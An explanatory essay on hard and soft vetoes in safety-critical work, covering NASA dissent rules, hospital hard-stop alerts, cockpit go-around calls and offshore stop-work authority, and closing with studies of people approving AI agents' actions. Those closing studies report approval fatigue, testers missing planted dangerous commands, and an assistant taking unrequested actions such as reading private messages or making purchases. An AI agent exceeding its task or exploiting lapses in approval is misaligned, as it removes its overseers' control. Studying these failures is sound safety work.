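After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the accident board called for an independent authority over the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers of them. The board wanted this authority to be funded directly by NASA headquarters and to have no responsibility for costs or schedules (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, 2023). NASA (2013) also traces its protection of dissenting opinions to the board's report.

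NASA first proposed a system of "warrant holders", technical specialists independent of each programme's management and funding. According to Hyde and colleagues, the agency later moved towards the arrangement already used at its Goddard centre. Project managers there work alongside engineers and safety specialists who have separate funding and reporting lines.

NASA's technical authorities cover engineering, safety, and health. Under NASA's interim directive of December 2024 on space flight projects, they must formally agree to any remaining risk to safety or mission success. If people are at risk, those people must consent and the manager must accept the risk. NASA's governance handbook (2020) requires the organisation that set a requirement to approve any departure from it, unless it has delegated that power. This is a soft veto, because the project manager cannot overrule the decision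 alone but management one level higher can.

The engineering authority is less independent than its separate funding suggests. Under the interim directive, the project manager must agree to the engineering authority's appointment. The engineering authority also leads the project's engineering work, and so may have to assess a risk created by his or her own design.

### How a formal dissent moves upward

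NASA also lets people without technical authority challenge a decision. A team member who disagrees can support the decision anyway or file a formal dissent. When time permits, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on and each side's arguments and recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. Managers record their ruling and give it to the dissenter, who may appeal level by level up to the Administrator, the head of NASA.

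Writing the account together prevents the manager from softening the objection when reporting it upward, and turns a hint into an explicit claim. But the governance handbook requires a clear and sound rationale, which may discourage an engineer who has a well-founded worry and little data. NASA assigns technical authorities to help such engineers collect evidence and prepare their case.

Many serious disagreements never reach this process. Hyde and colleagues describe "churn", in which an argument drags on and distracts the team. It most often starts when people still strongly disagree after a programme accepts a risk, but nobody files a formal dissent to force a ruling. The number of formal dissents is therefore a poor measure of how much people disagree.

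A formal dissent doesn't necessarily stop the work. Under the interim directive, a ruling should preferably come before the project acts, but a manager may "proceed at risk" while the dissent moves upward if this seems best for the project. The next level of both management and technical authority must be told of the decision. Until they intervene, the dissent is only advisory. That may be acceptable if the project is building a part it can later scrap, but a ruling made after a launch comes too late to prevent it.

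Earlier rules put more emphasis on the technical authority's power to bind a project. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a technical authority's direction about its own requirements bound project management, whose options included accepting it or asking for a higher-level review.

NASA has been revising the current rules. According to its list of policy documents, NASA extended the interim directive to 31 January 2026 while a replacement, NPR 7120.5G, awaited approval. Its list of procedural requirements gave 3 August 2026 as the end date for the previous version, NPR 7120.5F. Both dates have passed, so a team copying the process would first need to check which version is in force.

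NASA (2026) announced in May that its associate administrator would also serve as chief engineer, and said this would protect autonomy in critical engineering decisions. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reports that Amit Kshatriya holds both posts. The mission directorates now report to the Administrator instead of to him.

This change could help a dissenter because the chief engineer, who hears engineering appeals, is now NASA's most senior civil servant and no longer has the mission directorates reporting to him. But it could also hurt a dissenter. Under the 2024 directive, technical authority passed from the Administrator to the associate administrator and then to the chief engineer. Now that one person holds the last two posts, an engineer who loses an appeal to him has one fewer independent person to turn to before the Administrator.

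NASA's outside safety advisory panel is worried about the capacity of the agency's technical authorities. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel said a strong technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and committed leaders. The panel warned that staff losses, changes of leadership and uncertain budgets could weaken oversight. NASA's announcement of the panel's report lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

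Whoever approves waivers also has to understand what they are approving. After an independent inquiry into Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said that the agency had approved departures from requirements from the start and had agreed to fly the spacecraft. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), he also said that design compromises and inadequate testing of hardware for flight had gone beyond what NASA fully understood. Giving engineers a separate reporting line protects them from a manager's deadline but does not supply missing test results.

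### What if nobody answers?

If someone other than the senior operator holds the override power, the rule needs a default for when that person cannot be reached. NASA allows the two sides in an urgent dispute to present their cases orally and write them up afterwards. A centre director can also request a fast hearing, including one with the Administrator. These measures help when there are hours or days to decide, but a control-room crew may have only ten minutes.

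If only the plant manager can override an objection and the manager doesn't answer the phone, the objection is in effect a hard veto if it stands until overridden. If it lapses after five minutes, the adviser has in effect only advisory authority, with the power to delay the action briefly.

Whether an objection should stand or lapse when the manager is unreachable depends on the loss from a needless stop. In the invented example from the expected-loss model, suppose the manager is unreachable for three objections in ten. If a needless stop causes a loss of 10 units, the expected loss is 8.2 when those objections stand and 10.2 when they lapse. If it causes a loss of 500 units, the expected loss is 22.2 when they stand and 18.4 when they lapse, and letting them stand is worse than having no adviser.

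Each default also gives someone a reason not to try very hard to reach the manager. The supervisor benefits from an unanswered call if objections then lapse, and the adviser benefits if they stand. A third crew member should therefore make and log the calls.

Either default matters less if the plant has a list of deputies. The decision can then pass down to whoever is available, as under the US rule on emergency departures from a reactor's licence. A plant could call the manager first, a deputy after two minutes, and then another senior operator on shift who did not make the original decision. For the few cases when none of them is available, the plant should decide in advance which action the crew can most safely maintain while they keep calling.

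## What happens when nobody can override an objection?

A hard veto protects a team from a senior operator who will not listen, but it leaves no remedy when the adviser is wrong. True hard vetoes are uncommon, since most organisations that use the term allow some way to override the block, such as a phone call to a pharmacist or a captain's right to break rules in an emergency. Much of the evidence therefore concerns vetoes that are hard to override, and a veto that nobody could override would probably cause longer delays.

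### The Philadelphia drug trial

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who prescribed both drugs to warn them, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. Brian Strom and his colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether blocking the order would work better. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial.

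The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals and covered nearly 2,000 clinicians, about 95 percent of them resident doctors. Half continued to receive the pharmacist's call. For the other half, the prescribing software refused the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. These clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one type of pneumonia. They entered that reason only seven times. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because getting past it was deliberately inconvenient.

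The block was therefore a strict soft veto, with a pharmacist usually holding the override, while the phone call was advisory. The trial is thus a rare randomised comparison of two levels of authority, although the adviser also differed, since a program imposed the block and a person made the call. In the phone-call group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared.

| | Pharmacist's call | Nearly hard stop |
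|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with at least one alert | 45 | 55 |
| Alerts | 148 | 194 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 20 (13.5%) | 111 (57.2%) |

The reordering rate fell by half, from 86.5 to 42.8 percent. Strom and Schinnar say clinicians in the blocked group were 88 percent less likely to reorder, but this figure comes from an adjusted odds ratio of 0.12 and exaggerates the difference in probability. The ten-minute limit may also favour the block, because the block appeared immediately and a pharmacist might have called later. The block worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, though it still worked better than the phone call when the trial ended.

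Four patients in the blocked group did not get drugs they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient was not given it preventively. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had initially rejected the study because it thought the block was so obviously better that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

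The alerts involved 52 patients in the blocked group, and about 8 percent of them had a delay. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 19 percent. The researchers looked for delays every month but did not review the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. The trial therefore counted the harm from needless stops but not the harm that the block prevented. Strom and Schinnar accept that they cannot say which was greater.

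The hospitals later went back to having a pharmacist call. About 300 of their patients a year receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (The Leapfrog Group, 2025), which is a guide for US hospitals on testing their prescribing software, recommends an alert for this combination but no hard stop. A doctor who needs to prescribe both drugs can monitor the patient's clotting closely, and may also lower the warfarin dose, but not if the software blocks the order.

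Leapfrog reserves hard stops for the very few orders whose risks always outweigh their benefits, such as injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal canal. Strom gave HCPLive, a medical news site, the similar example of prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. With orders like these, the senior operator has little special knowledge that could justify an override.

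### Other trials of hard stops

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. They counted an alert as a hard stop if it prevented an action altogether or required a third party to override it. Their results therefore mix hard vetoes with soft vetoes that someone other than the prescriber can override.

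Most of the studies reported improvements. Four compared hard stops with soft stops, which clinicians could override by entering a reason, and hard stops worked better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for physically restraining a patient, both worked equally well. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* quotes the reviewers' finding that no study had compared rates of patient harm under the two kinds of alert. The studies are therefore better evidence that hard stops change what clinicians do than that they make patients safer.

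Hard stops work well when little depends on the blocked action. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a study by Procop and colleagues in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned after only 3 percent of the blocks, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. That figure does not account for the time doctors spent on the phone. A doctor who cannot repeat a test usually still has the first result, but a patient refused warfarin has no protection against clots.

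A children's hospital in California tried to reduce its use of intravenous acetaminophen, an expensive form of a common painkiller. From April 2021, its software ended every order after 24 hours, and doctors had to prescribe the drug again if a patient still needed it. Use did not fall over the following year. In a survey of 88 nurses and prescribers, 40 reported problems, most often delays for patients in pain, and the hospital withdrew the rule. Use in the cardiac intensive care unit had fallen earlier, after a pharmacist joined the doctors' rounds and recommended other forms of the drug. The pharmacist, who could only advise, seems to have achieved more than the 24-hour rule, although the hospital did not compare the two in a controlled trial.

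A more recent review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), offers little help in choosing between levels of authority because it grouped alerts by whether they interrupted the clinician and did not separate hard stops from soft ones. Of its 69 studies of prescribing alerts, 58 found better prescribing. These included 8 of the 13 randomised trials and 50 of the 56 other studies, so weaker study designs may have made alerts look more effective than they are. Seven studies reported benefits to patients. One found more infections after surgery, though its authors considered the rate acceptable.

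### When either pilot can abandon a landing

A go-around means abandoning a landing and climbing away. In March 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration recommended that operators adopt a written policy allowing either pilot to call for one and requiring the pilot flying to respond immediately. It was reacting to an accident in which an airliner ran off the end of a runway. The pilot monitoring the approach could not see the far end and said "Let's go around", but the pilot flying replied that he could see it, and he landed.

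In Europe, EASA's *Go-Around Callout and Immediate Response* (2010) supported the recommendation but did not make it mandatory. In the US, the FAA's *Verification of Go-Around Callout Written Policy (Parts 121, 135, and 91K)* (2011), a notice that is no longer active, gave inspectors guidance on checking for a written policy. The go-around call is therefore binding only where the operator has made it so.

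Under such a policy, the captain can still use emergency powers to land despite the call if the aircraft is on fire or almost out of fuel. The call also stops being binding soon after touchdown, because crews normally commit to stopping once they have selected reverse thrust.

Flight crews rarely abandon unstable approaches, even though their own rules tell them to. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is outside set limits, for example on its speed or rate of descent. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only about 3 percent of those. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would abandon about 12 of them.

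These figures do not show how often one pilot called for a go-around and the other refused. They probably reflect mostly approaches on which neither pilot called for one, where a binding call cannot help. In an earlier study of runway accidents, the same foundation judged that a go-around would have prevented 83 percent of the cases in which an aircraft ran off the runway.

Pilots may continue unstable approaches because these have seemed harmless in their own experience. A pilot who makes 400 approaches a year would see about 16 unstable ones at the average rate, or 160 in ten years. By the calculation that Eypasch and colleagues recommended to surgeons, landing safely from all 160 would not rule out an accident rate as high as about 1.9 percent for unstable approaches, and no airline could accept a rate close to that.

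Another explanation is that the limits are too strict. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the final report by Blajev and Curtis (2017), led to a proposal for more flexible ones. Curtis told the aviation safety publication Premium on Safety (2020) that, under the proposal, a crew slightly outside the limits could continue if it reasonably expected to be within them by the next checkpoint. Blajev and Curtis reasoned that pilots would be more likely to follow rules that matched the conditions they fly in.

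In the expected-loss model, looser limits would lower the false-objection rate and might also lower the detection rate. The monitoring pilot would also have to predict whether the approach would improve, and a prediction is easier to dispute than an airspeed reading. An airline could avoid some of those disputes by keeping one checkpoint at low altitude where any remaining deviation requires a go-around.

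### A captain and a dispatcher who both have to agree

Before departure, a US airline captain and dispatcher each hold a hard veto. Once the aircraft is in the air, the dispatcher's veto becomes a soft one, which the captain can override. Section 121.627 of the US aviation regulations forbids the captain to continue towards an airport if either of them believes the flight cannot get there safely, unless the captain believes there is no safer option. In that case, the flight becomes an emergency.

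Under Section 121.557, a captain who has to decide immediately in an emergency may depart from company procedures, weather limits and the regulations as far as safety requires. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency must tell the captain, find out what the captain has decided and record it. A dispatcher who cannot reach the crew must declare an emergency and take whatever action seems necessary. Whoever uses these powers must report any departure from the rules in writing, the dispatcher within ten days and the captain within ten days of returning to home base.

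The report comes too late to affect the flight, but a captain who invents an emergency to win an argument has to defend the claim afterwards. The dispatcher's record makes the claim harder to defend because it shows what the captain knew at the time.

Little public evidence shows how often dispatchers refuse to sign. Most disagreements probably end with more fuel, a different route or a later departure. A useful study would compare the first plan with the one that both people signed, and ask independent dispatchers whether the changes made the flight safer.

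### Stopping work offshore

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government required offshore oil and gas companies to give every worker the authority to stop work. Under section 250.1930 of its offshore rules, adopted in 2013, anyone may stop a job or decline a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental damage. People who receive a stop-work order must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, and companies may not punish workers for using this authority.

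The person with ultimate work authority, who is in overall charge of the facility, decides when a stopped job restarts, not the worker who stopped it. Work may resume once this person determines that the danger has passed or never existed. They must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

A roustabout, an offshore labourer, can stop a crane lift over the objections of the crane operator and the deck supervisor, but the head of the facility can restart it ten minutes later. The roustabout therefore has a hard veto against the immediate team and a soft veto against the person in overall charge. The head of the facility can quickly correct a mistaken objection, but may also be under pressure to stay on schedule. A company could strengthen the veto by requiring the head of the facility, before restarting the lift, to speak to the worker or get a second opinion from a safety specialist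 who reports to someone else.

The head of the facility also has an exception for emergencies that create an imminent danger, and may then take whatever action seems most effective at reducing the danger. For example, a worker's order to stop should not prevent the crew from sealing a well that has begun to leak.

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority from their employers in April 2010, but nobody used it to halt the job before the blowout, which killed 11 people. The crew had accepted a mistaken explanation for an abnormal pressure test, so many of them probably saw no danger, though others may have had doubts and kept quiet. A rule against punishment might have helped those with doubts, but the rest needed somebody to question the test result.

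### How hard vetoes fail

The most obvious danger is that an adviser's mistake becomes final. The consequences are usually small if the block leaves the team in a safe position. A mistaken go-around call uses some extra fuel and takes perhaps 15 minutes, and an overcautious dispatcher delays the passengers. But in the Philadelphia trial, mistaken or badly handled blocks left patients without treatment for up to three days, even though a phone call could have lifted the blocks. A doctor who gives up on an order may turn to the next patient and forget about it. After a block, somebody should check that the patient or plant is getting what it needs in some other way.

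Delay can also do harm when the adviser is right. A doctor may be wrong to combine warfarin with one antibiotic, but the patient still has an infection. In Philadelphia, doctors prescribing warfarin could easily proceed by stopping the antibiotic, but the blocking message did not suggest another one. An adviser who blocks a treatment should share responsibility for finding a replacement, but does not necessarily need the power to choose it.

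A needless stop usually does more harm the longer it lasts, which the simple expected-loss model leaves out. Suppose each needless stop in the invented example does 10 units of harm at once and another 10 for every hour it lasts. A hard veto is then the best rule if needless stops last less than about eight and a half hours on average. If they last three days, each does 730 units of harm, and the team would do better with no adviser. An organisation could account for this by making a veto final for a limited period and then letting someone outside the team lift it.

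People also find ways around blocks. TechTarget describes examples from the review by Powers and colleagues. After one hospital required a stated purpose for chemotherapy before a note could be completed, doctors recorded the purpose no more often than before, and some avoided the template. In another study, staff seem to have entered false data to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. These workarounds can be worse than an open override, because they leave misleading records and the adviser believes the block has worked.

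Three of the ten studies that asked about users' experience found poor acceptance. Hospitals with better acceptance had involved staff in the design and responded quickly to complaints, and one thought it helped that the hard stops were rare. AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute care setting* (2023) summarises a medication-safety bulletin that similarly recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops.

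Workarounds are harder in the cases involving people. A captain cannot quietly avoid the dispatcher's signature, and everyone on deck can see whether a lift has stopped. An airline would weaken its rule, though, if it let a captain take a refused release to a second dispatcher without mentioning the first one's objection. A captain can also ignore a go-around call, as the pilot in the overrun did, so the airline has to review such cases afterwards.

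People may also leave a veto unused because of the disruption and awkwardness it causes. Calling for a go-around delays the flight, burns fuel and may embarrass the other pilot, while stopping an offshore job can leave a whole crew idle. The person who objects bears much of the awkwardness and rarely finds out whether there would have been an accident. Protecting them from punishment solves only part of the problem. Managers can also treat a reasonable but mistaken stop as normal work, and define in advance the readings that require one. The adviser then only has to report a number, which is easier than accusing a colleague of bad judgement.

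If advisers hesitate because they expect a block to last, they could object more often when someone can lift the veto quickly, as in the offshore case, than when it is permanent. None of these studies measured how often people object when the same veto is easier or harder to lift.

### Is there a safe state to return to?

A hard veto works best when blocking the decision leaves the team in a known safe state, one it can reach reliably and maintain while it works out what to do. How long the state remains safe matters as much as whether it exists.

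| Decision blocked | What the team is left with | When it stops being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Departure of a flight | An aircraft parked at the gate | Rarely |
| Landing | An aircraft climbing away | When fuel runs low, there is a fire, or the crew mishandles the climb |
| Take-off | An aircraft braking on the runway | Once it is too fast to stop in the remaining distance |
| Crane lift | A load hanging or lowered to the deck | If wind moves the load or people are below it |
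| Prescription of two interacting drugs | A patient without one of them | As the untreated condition gets worse |
| Cut in a reactor's water injection | Pumps running at full flow | If there is no leak and the cooling loop fills |

During a take-off, a call to stop could prevent an accident at one moment and cause one a few seconds later. Before each take-off, the crew calculates a decision speed. Below that speed, the aircraft can stop on the runway, but above it, continuing is usually safer than braking. BCA (2019), a business aviation magazine, reports that operators disagree about who should be able to reject a take-off. Some give that power only to the captain and let the first officer offer an opinion, while others let either pilot call for it and require the other to comply.

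Letting either pilot stop a takeoff makes sense below the decision speed if they have agreed beforehand which faults justify stopping. Above that speed, a veto that nobody can override would be dangerous, because the crew has no time to find out whether the pilot calling for a stop has noticed something that makes the aircraft unable to fly.

Even a go-around, which pilots normally treat as the safe choice, carries some risk. AIN (2015), an aviation news outlet, reports that a US airline safety team studied accidents and incidents in which pilots had lost control, four of which happened during go-arounds. In some, the aircraft slowed until it stalled. The US regulator, the FAA, responded with *Scenario-Based Go-Around Training* (2015), which encourages airlines to practise go-arounds in realistic situations.

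In normal flying, a medium-haul pilot makes about one go-around a year and a long-haul pilot perhaps one every five or ten years, so pilots get little practice at them. If crews abandoned every unstable approach instead of 3 percent of them, the number of go-arounds from unstable approaches would rise about 33-fold. An airline that wants its pilots to use their veto more often should therefore first train them to fly go-arounds.

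The risk from a go-around also depends on the aircraft's condition. Most flights have enough fuel for another approach, but the DC-8 that crashed near Portland circled until its fuel ran out. By the end, the crew needed to land, and a hard veto on landing would have made things worse by forcing another climb and circuit.

The same problem arises in emergencies, when the senior operator's proposed action may be the way to reach a safe state and the adviser may not realise this in the few seconds available. Blocking routine maintenance leaves equipment in its current condition, which is usually tolerable for a while, but blocking a crew from shutting a leaking valve keeps the leak going.

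One solution is to let the adviser stop actions that take the system away from its safe state but not actions that return it there. For example, the adviser could block a reactor restart but not a shutdown. The organisation must agree in advance which direction is safe, and the rule does not help when that depends on the diagnosis, as in the reactor example.

An emergency exception covers some of the remaining cases, but it usually lets the person whose decision was blocked decide whether there is an emergency. If that person only has to feel certain to invoke it, the exception cancels the veto exactly when a confident mistake is most dangerous. The captain's exception for continuing a flight is narrower, because it requires the captain to believe that no safer option exists. A control room could similarly require the supervisor to state what harm waiting would cause and how soon. The adviser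 can check a claim such as "The pressuriser will be full in four minutes" against the instruments.

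## What changes when a person and an AI system check each other?

Most of the advisers described so far were people, and the rest were fixed-rule programs such as prescribing alerts. An AI system can be either the adviser or the operator. An AI adviser does not get bored, but the human operator has to decide when to believe it. If the AI is the operator, it can propose actions faster than a human adviser can read them.

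Most of the evidence about AI advisers concerns systems with only advisory authority, whose advice people were free to ignore. Human advisers have mostly been studied approving an AI agent's actions one at a time, which gives them a hard veto because the agent cannot act without their consent.

### Too much trust and too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance on a machine as accepting its incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting its correct advice. In the expected-loss model, an operator who under-relies on an adviser has a low u, the chance of dropping an unsafe decision after an objection. An operator who over-relies has a high s, the chance of dropping a safe decision after an objection. A study has to measure both kinds of error, because someone who accepts all of a machine's advice never under-relies on it but over-relies whenever the advice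 is wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets covering more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time (u = 0.34). When it was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer 20 percent of the time (s = 0.2). Under-reliance on the AI was therefore the bigger problem.

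Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which the AI and a first person judge the case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right, and rejected its answer in 47 percent of those where it was wrong. In 100 typical cases, the AI would correctly disagree with the first person about 21 times and wrongly disagree about 13 times. The table shows the results for those cases at the 71 and 47 percent rates, along with the result of always siding with the AI.

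| Who settles the disagreement | Wrong judgements corrected, of 21 | Right judgements abandoned, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7 | 3 |
| A second person, judging independently | 15 | 7 |
| The AI | 21 | 13 |

The second person corrects eight more errors than the first and abandons four more right judgements. The second person therefore does better, unless abandoning a right judgement does about twice as much harm as keeping a wrong one. Letting the AI decide gives the same net gain as the second person, but it corrects more errors and abandons more right judgements.

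The researchers simulated the tie-breaker by combining judgements that people had made separately without AI advice. A real tie-breaker who knew about the disagreement might behave differently. The procedure also takes more work, because 22 to 49 percent of cases needed a second person, depending on the task. Explaining the AI's reasoning was not a reliable substitute. The separate judgements were still more accurate in 11 of the 16 tests of explained advice, which came from four of the datasets.

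Correct AI advice improved the accuracy of radiographers and students more than incorrect advice reduced it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 students and qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands, before and after seeing an AI's assessment. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same X-ray twice. The AI was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The researchers collected their data in 2021.

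Over-reliance on AI is easy to overestimate because people and AI systems often make the same mistakes independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who could see an incorrect AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). When the AI ran in the background, out of the doctors' sight, they still made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40 percent). Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which is small enough to be due to chance.

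Some experts follow bad advice against their own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. A team that first tries out an AI adviser on easy cases may lead its operators to trust it in the same way.

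People may become less willing to revise their beliefs after an AI appears to make a mistake. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, the AI sometimes contradicted something a participant was almost sure of. Participants then revised their beliefs on the next task in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.0 percent otherwise. The evidence is only suggestive, because these contradictions were concentrated among people who seldom revised their beliefs anyway.

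### Steering that resists and steering that takes over

The closest test of soft against hard machine authority used simple automation in cars, not AI. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared three ways of keeping a driver from steering into a vehicle in the blind spot. The first sounded a warning. The second, soft protection, made the steering wheel harder to turn, but the driver could still change lanes by using more force. The third, hard protection, cancelled the driver's steering.

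A driving simulator study compared three systems: a warning, soft protection that made the steering wheel heavier, and hard protection. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two systems. Soft protection did about as well as the warning. It differs from a soft veto in an organisation because the driver overrides it by force instead of giving a reason, and nobody else has time to review the override.

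A later experiment at the same university shows the downside of hard protection when the system misses a hazard. Alzamili (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, gave 24 drivers soft protection and 24 drivers hard protection. Each driver faced two hazards that the system could detect and two that it could not. In one of the two undetectable cases, the system stopped a lane change because of a motorbike in the blind spot, and then the car in front suddenly stopped. Braking alone was unlikely to prevent a crash, so the driver had to steer.

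| Crashes in 48 hazardous events | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable hazards: side collisions | 6 | 0 |
| Detectable hazards: rear-end collisions | 1 | 3 |
| Undetectable hazards: side collisions | 23 | 20 |
| Undetectable hazards: rear-end collisions | 9 | 20 |

Overall, drivers crashed 39 times with soft protection and 43 times with hard protection. If all crashes are equally bad, these figures favour hard protection only when the system can detect more than two-thirds of the hazards. The threshold is uncertain because the counts are small, but any team choosing between soft and hard machine authority needs to know what share of hazards its system will be unable to detect.

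Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), had made the same point with the example of a petrol tanker that brakes suddenly in front of a car. Hard protection works well if its designers can guarantee that the machine's judgement is never wrong, but in this example it could stop the driver from swerving to avoid the tanker.

Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, then extended the system's detection range and tested only hazards within it. Drivers without help crashed in 27 of 40 events, those with soft protection in 10 and those with hard protection in none. A mixed system, which took over the steering only for vehicles in the blind spot and otherwise made the wheel heavier, had 5 crashes, and drivers trusted it more than the hard system. This design is attractive for other teams too,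 because the machine overrides the human only when it detects something the human cannot see.

Training also helped drivers use the mixed system. Among 42 drivers who returned once a week, crashes fell from 77 in 168 events without assistance to 26 on the first day with it, then to 8 and finally to none. Some of that improvement may have come from drivers getting used to the test scenarios.

The designers of these systems knew which vehicles their sensors could not detect. An AI adviser's blind spots are much harder to list, so it is riskier to assume that a hard veto would work as well as it did in the favourable tests.

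### Asking first or waiting for objections

A human adviser can check an AI operator in two main ways. In the first, called management by consent, the AI waits for the adviser to approve each action. In the second, the AI announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the adviser stops it within a limited time.

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action every ten seconds and the adviser needs 30 seconds to understand each one. If the agent must wait for approval, it works at a third of its normal speed. If it waits only ten seconds for an objection, the adviser can properly examine just one action in three. But an adviser who must approve every action may speed up by approving actions without understanding them, and then the two rules have the same effect.

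A time limit also makes the adviser choose when to object. Objecting early may mean relying on too little evidence, but waiting for more may leave no time to stop the action or find a better one. This problem is similar to the default in a soft veto when nobody answers the phone, but the adviser may face it hundreds of times a day.

### Why consent broke down in the cockpit

Pilots had trouble checking automated proposals long before AI agents existed. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) describes an experiment in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The aircraft's automation, which was not AI, proposed how to carry out the instructions, and the pilots decided whether to consent.

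In every descent, either the instruction included conflicting goals or the automation would carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially when short of time, and so failed to stop the automation. They had the most difficulty when the conflict was in how the automation carried out the instruction.

One plausible reason is that a pilot who agrees with the goal may think the proposal needs no further checking. To find an implementation error, the pilot has to predict what the automation will do several steps ahead and compare that with the instruction. An adviser to the pilots would have to do the same, so a hard veto would not have made these conflicts easier to see.

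AI agents create the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it allows whatever commands the script contains. As in the cockpit, the person agrees to a reasonable-looking goal but cannot see how the machine will pursue it.

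### How people approve AI agents' actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests by default with an automated check. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the data behind the change.

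Users approved 97 percent of requests to run individual actions. As with overrides of prescribing alerts, a high approval rate may be correct, because most commands are safe. A better test is whether people notice the dangerous ones. In a coding study for Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time.

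Handling more requests seems to have made testers less likely to reject dangerous commands. They rejected about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but the report does not say how many safe commands it would have blocked in the study. Anthropic was also explaining a change to its own product. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers whose own files were at risk.

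Even with a hard veto, these testers would stop only about 14 of 100 dangerous commands, whereas the adviser in the expected-loss example stopped 35 of 100 unsafe decisions with only advisory authority.

People did much better in a shorter experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

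Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. If going beyond the task counts as unsafe, that is a detection rate of about 60 percent and a false-objection rate of about 6 percent. They took about eight seconds per action. Blocking varied widely by action, with 88 percent of participants letting the assistant phone the airport but only 21 percent letting it announce publicly that they were travelling.

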